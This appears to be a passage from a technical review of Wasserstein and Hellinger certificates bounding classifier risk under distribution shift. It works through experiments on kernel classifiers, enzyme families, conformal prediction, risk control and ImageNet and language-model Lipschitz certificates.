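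The formulas in the paper's appendix help explain the difference between the two transport certificates. The Jensen–Shannon loss changes at a rate of at most 0.315 with the logits, so L is 0.315 times the product of the weight matrices' norms. The dual certificate depends on H, a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and H grows roughly like the square of that product. If every weight matrix has norm 2, a network with two matrices has an L of 1.26 and an H of 15.6, while a network with four has an L of 5.0 and an H of 279. The Lipschitz term L·ρ reaches 1, the maximum loss, at a distance of 0.79 for the smaller network and 0.20 for the larger one. If the dual parameter γ equals H, the dual term γ·ρ₂² reaches 1 at distances of only 0.25 and 0.06.

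The comparison somewhat understated how tight the dual certificate can be. Weber and colleagues require γ to be at least H, although anything above H/2 is enough. They also bound the curvature of the loss by ½, while a direct calculation for two classes gives about 0.16. With both improvements, the dual term for the larger network reaches 1 at a distance of 0.10 instead of 0.06, but the dual certificate is still worse than the Lipschitz certificate.

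It is less clear why width mattered. The networks used spectral normalisation, and if this had held every norm at exactly 1, L would have been 0.315 at any width or depth. Either the norms were larger than 1, or the networks became flatter while the certificate stayed the same.

Translations of wide, overlapping Gaussians are unusually favourable to the Hellinger certificate. A shift of 0.1 is small compared with a standard deviation of 1, so the Hellinger distance is only 0.035. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the same shift would leave almost no overlap. The Hellinger distance would exceed 0.99999 and the certificate would give no useful bound, while the Lipschitz certificate with L = 1.26 would still limit the rise in risk to 0.126. Real images are closer to the second case because they occupy a thin part of pixel space. Nobody has a formula that converts one distance into the other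 on real data.

Even on the favourable data, the Hellinger bound is well above the true risk. The best classifier for this mixture has its boundary halfway between the two centres. If every point moves 0.5 towards one side, the error rate rises from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent in one class and falls to 0.6 per cent in the other. The overall error rate rises to 3.7 per cent, but the Hellinger bound is 15.2 per cent. The fall in one class offsets much of the rise in the other, and neither kind of certificate accounts for this. The comparison therefore shows which certificate was tightest for these networks and shifts, but not that any of them was close to the true risk.

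### Kernel classifiers under attack

Cranko and colleagues report a much closer match between bound and risk. They generated 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on MNIST digits, with weights drawn uniformly from −2 to 2. For each classifier, they plotted the Lipschitz bound R_P + ρ·L against the adversarial risk, which is the average loss after an attacker moves every image by up to ρ. The points lay close to the diagonal, where the bound equals the risk, and Cranko and colleagues conclude that the bounds are tight in practice.

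The attack removes three of the five sources of slack. An attacker raises the loss on every image, so no decreases offset the increases, and moves each image in a direction that the classifier responds to. The limit on how far the attacker can move an image is also the radius in the bound, so there is no distance to estimate. The two remaining sources are the difference between the average slope and the steepest slope, and any error in L.

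The choice of classifier keeps the first of these small. A Gaussian bump is steepest one bandwidth from its centre, and Cranko and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between digits, so a typical digit lies where a typical bump is close to its steepest. Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the median distance, the slope is still more than 70 per cent of its maximum. Adding bumps with random weights complicates this, but a trained deep network has no comparable feature that makes it equally steep at all of its data.

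The measured gap between the bound and the adversarial risk also depends on how accurate L is. If L comes from a numerical search for the steepest gradient, the search may stop too early and underestimate L, which makes the bound too low and the gap too narrow. The gap can also look too wide, because the attack uses gradient search and may miss the most harmful change.

The experiment used random, untrained classifiers and no real distribution shift. It supports the theory for smooth functions whose slope varies little, but it is weak evidence about deep networks.

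### Predicting errors across enzyme families

Chen and Xia tested their bound on natural shifts between enzyme families. The task, from a public competition, was to predict the temperature at which a mutated enzyme loses its structure, and the data covered about 9,000 mutations in 180 families. They trained a three-layer network on the largest family, with 20 input features and absolute error as the loss, and treated each of the other 179 families as a shifted distribution. In a plot of test error against estimated bound, the overall trend lay just below the diagonal, so the bound was usually a little higher than the error.

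This is the closest match on real data among these experiments, but it does not show that a certified bound is tight, because the plotted values are estimates of a bound. Their algorithm, DataShifts, takes the network's Lipschitz constant as an input. They cite Fazlyab and colleagues for a method of computing such constants, but in describing the experiment they do not report the constant, how they obtained it or whether it was a proven upper bound. Their estimate of the transport distance can also be too low.

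The label term may explain much of the agreement. With absolute error, the bound is

R_Q ≤ R_P + L_f·S_X + S_Y,

where S_X measures the shift in the inputs and S_Y the change in the labels along the transport plan. Suppose that every enzyme in the source family has a temperature of 50 degrees and every enzyme in the target family has 70. A network that always predicts 50 has L_f = 0 and R_P = 0, and S_Y is 20, so the bound is 20 degrees. That is exactly the error on the target family, although the bound makes no use of the network's sensitivity or the distance between the inputs.

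Chen and Xia use the result to explain why predictions failed, by separating the contribution of the inputs from that of the labels. This doesn't require the estimates to be sound, but they do have to divide the error correctly between the two terms. Even if the total is generally close to the error, that division could be wrong.

### Transport distance as a training signal

In conformal prediction, the coverage gap is the difference between the target and actual coverage. Xu and colleagues use the square-root bound on this gap to justify reducing the transport distance during training. They assume that developers have labelled data from several sources, such as road segments, and that the new data will be an unknown mixture of these sources.

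For each source, their method weights the calibration scores so that their inputs resemble that source's inputs. Any remaining difference between the weighted scores and the source's own scores must come from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, or from errors in the weights. The method measures this difference by W1, multiplies it by a factor β, and adds it to the training loss. Since the scores are single numbers, W1 is the area between two distribution functions. The method does not need the network's Lipschitz constant, and the number of input dimensions does not affect the W1 calculation.

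They tested the method on six datasets, covering aircraft wing noise, traffic speeds and the spread of influenza. In a preliminary test with ordinary training, a larger W1 between the scores tended to go with a larger average coverage gap. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always increase together, ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 and was higher than the correlation for total variation distance on five of the six datasets. W1 is therefore a reasonable signal to train on, even if the bound that contains it is loose.

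With the new method, the coverage gap averaged 3.1 percentage points over targets from 10 to 90 per cent. The prediction sets were 38 per cent smaller on average than those of a worst-case method that guarantees coverage for every mixture. They were larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction, because the extra term in the loss makes the predictions less accurate. Raising β reduces the coverage gap further but makes the sets larger.

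The square-root bound did not guarantee a gap as small as the 3.1 points. With a score density of at most 2, that would require a W1 of at most 0.031²/4, or about 0.00024.

Xu and colleagues derive a separate guarantee that does not use transport distance. For each source, they take the difference between the two distribution functions at the threshold that defines the prediction sets. The coverage gap on any mixture is at most the largest of these differences. If the target is 90 per cent and the largest difference is 4 percentage points, coverage is at least 86 per cent. Their sets were on average 26.9 per cent smaller than those of the worst-case method set to the same guaranteed level. They were smaller on four datasets, about the same size on one and larger on the wing data. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because the derivation treats the input weights and score distributions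 as known, whereas the experiments estimated both.

### Risk control with a transport ball

Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025), in *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the transport distance in the guarantee itself. They choose the width of a prediction interval so that, for every distribution in a Wasserstein-2 ball around the calibration sample, the probability that the true value falls outside the interval stays below a target, such as 10 per cent.

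They need no Lipschitz constant, because they compute how far each calibration point has to move to become an error. In the simplest version, only the labels can move. Suppose there are 250 calibration points, 15 of which already lie outside the interval, and the radius is 2. The squared distances of the adversary's moves can then add up to at most 250 × 2² = 1,000. If the nearest points inside the interval are 1, 2, 3 and so on units from its edge, pushing them out uses 1, 4, 9 and so on of that total. The adversary can push out 13 whole points and most of a fourteenth, so the worst error rate is 28.9/250, or 11.6 per cent, and the interval has to be wider.

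The theorem covers a new distribution if its distance from the old one is at most ρ − ρ_n, where ρ_n is an allowance for sampling error in the calibration data. But Iutzeler and Mazoyer point out that nobody can compute ρ_n explicitly, and that it shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. In their experiments, they instead use a rule-of-thumb value proportional to 1/√n.

They tested the method on artificial data with five features. They fitted a linear predictor to 500 points, used 250 for calibration and 250 for evaluation, and repeated this 100 times. The shift added Gaussian noise to the features, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each and a mean of 0.25 in the first. They give the size of the shift as 0.612 and the sampling allowance as 0.894, for a total radius of about 1.5.

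A radius of 0.5 was too small for satisfactory coverage even without a shift. A radius of 1 was enough without the shift but not with it, and a radius of 2 was enough in both cases. Two standard methods based on concentration inequalities make no allowance for shift, but their intervals were so wide that coverage was still satisfactory under it.

The stated shift size of 0.612 is another example of slack in the radius. It is the root-mean-square length of the added noise, which is the transport distance under one particular coupling. Adding noise to a Gaussian widens it only slightly, so a coupling that stretches the old distribution onto the new one gives a smaller distance. For standard normal features, the software's default, the Wasserstein-2 distance between the old and new inputs is only about 0.26.

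The success at radius 2 also does not directly test the theorem. Iutzeler and Mazoyer appear to have used the simple version, in which the adversary moves only labels, but the shift in this experiment moved only features. If the predictor multiplies a feature by 50, moving that feature by 0.25 changes the prediction error by as much as moving the label by 12.5. A label radius of 2 does not cover a change that large at every point. The bound is a guarantee in the theorem, but in this experiment it was a way to choose an interval width that happened to work.

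### ImageNet and language models

Weber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the two transport certificates did not apply to their ImageNet and language examples because the assumptions were too restrictive. Their own non-vacuous bounds for those models use the Hellinger distance, not a Lipschitz constant. Kumar and colleagues added noise to the input and also obtained useful certificates without the network's Lipschitz constant, but on smaller images.

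Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant have since reached ImageNet. Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy for them rather than a bound on risk under shift, but their figures imply such a bound. Their best model at a radius of 0.14 had a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent. If labels stay with their images, its error rate after a shift is at most

58.8 per cent + ρ/0.14,

apart from sampling and rounding errors. For ρ = 0.01, this gives 65.9 per cent, which is not vacuous. Guessing among 1,000 equally common classes would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

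The bound reaches 100 per cent at a transport distance of 0.058. The model trained for a radius of 1 does better at larger distances. Its certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent gives a bound of 77.6 per cent + ρ, where ρ is the transport distance, so the bound is vacuous once ρ reaches 0.224. Brightening a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level out of 255 moves it by 1.52, about seven times that distance. A certified Lipschitz constant can therefore give a non-vacuous bound at ImageNet scale, but only for average shifts much smaller than any change of camera is likely to cause.

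The results of Newhouse and colleagues suggest that useful bounds are even harder to obtain for language models. Their transformer that matched an ordinary model had a certificate of 10^264, and the version with a certificate of 10 was far less accurate. With the larger certificate, the bound for a loss with a range of 10 could be vacuous at a distance of 10^(−263). The smaller certificate could give a non-vacuous bound for a sufficiently small shift, but developers would first have to measure the distance between two bodies of text in the space of token vectors. None of the experiments above uses a certified Lipschitz constant to give a non-vacuous shift-risk bound for a language model. Another group may have published such a bound, but it would have had to overcome both the size of the certificate and the difficulty of defining a small change to a text.
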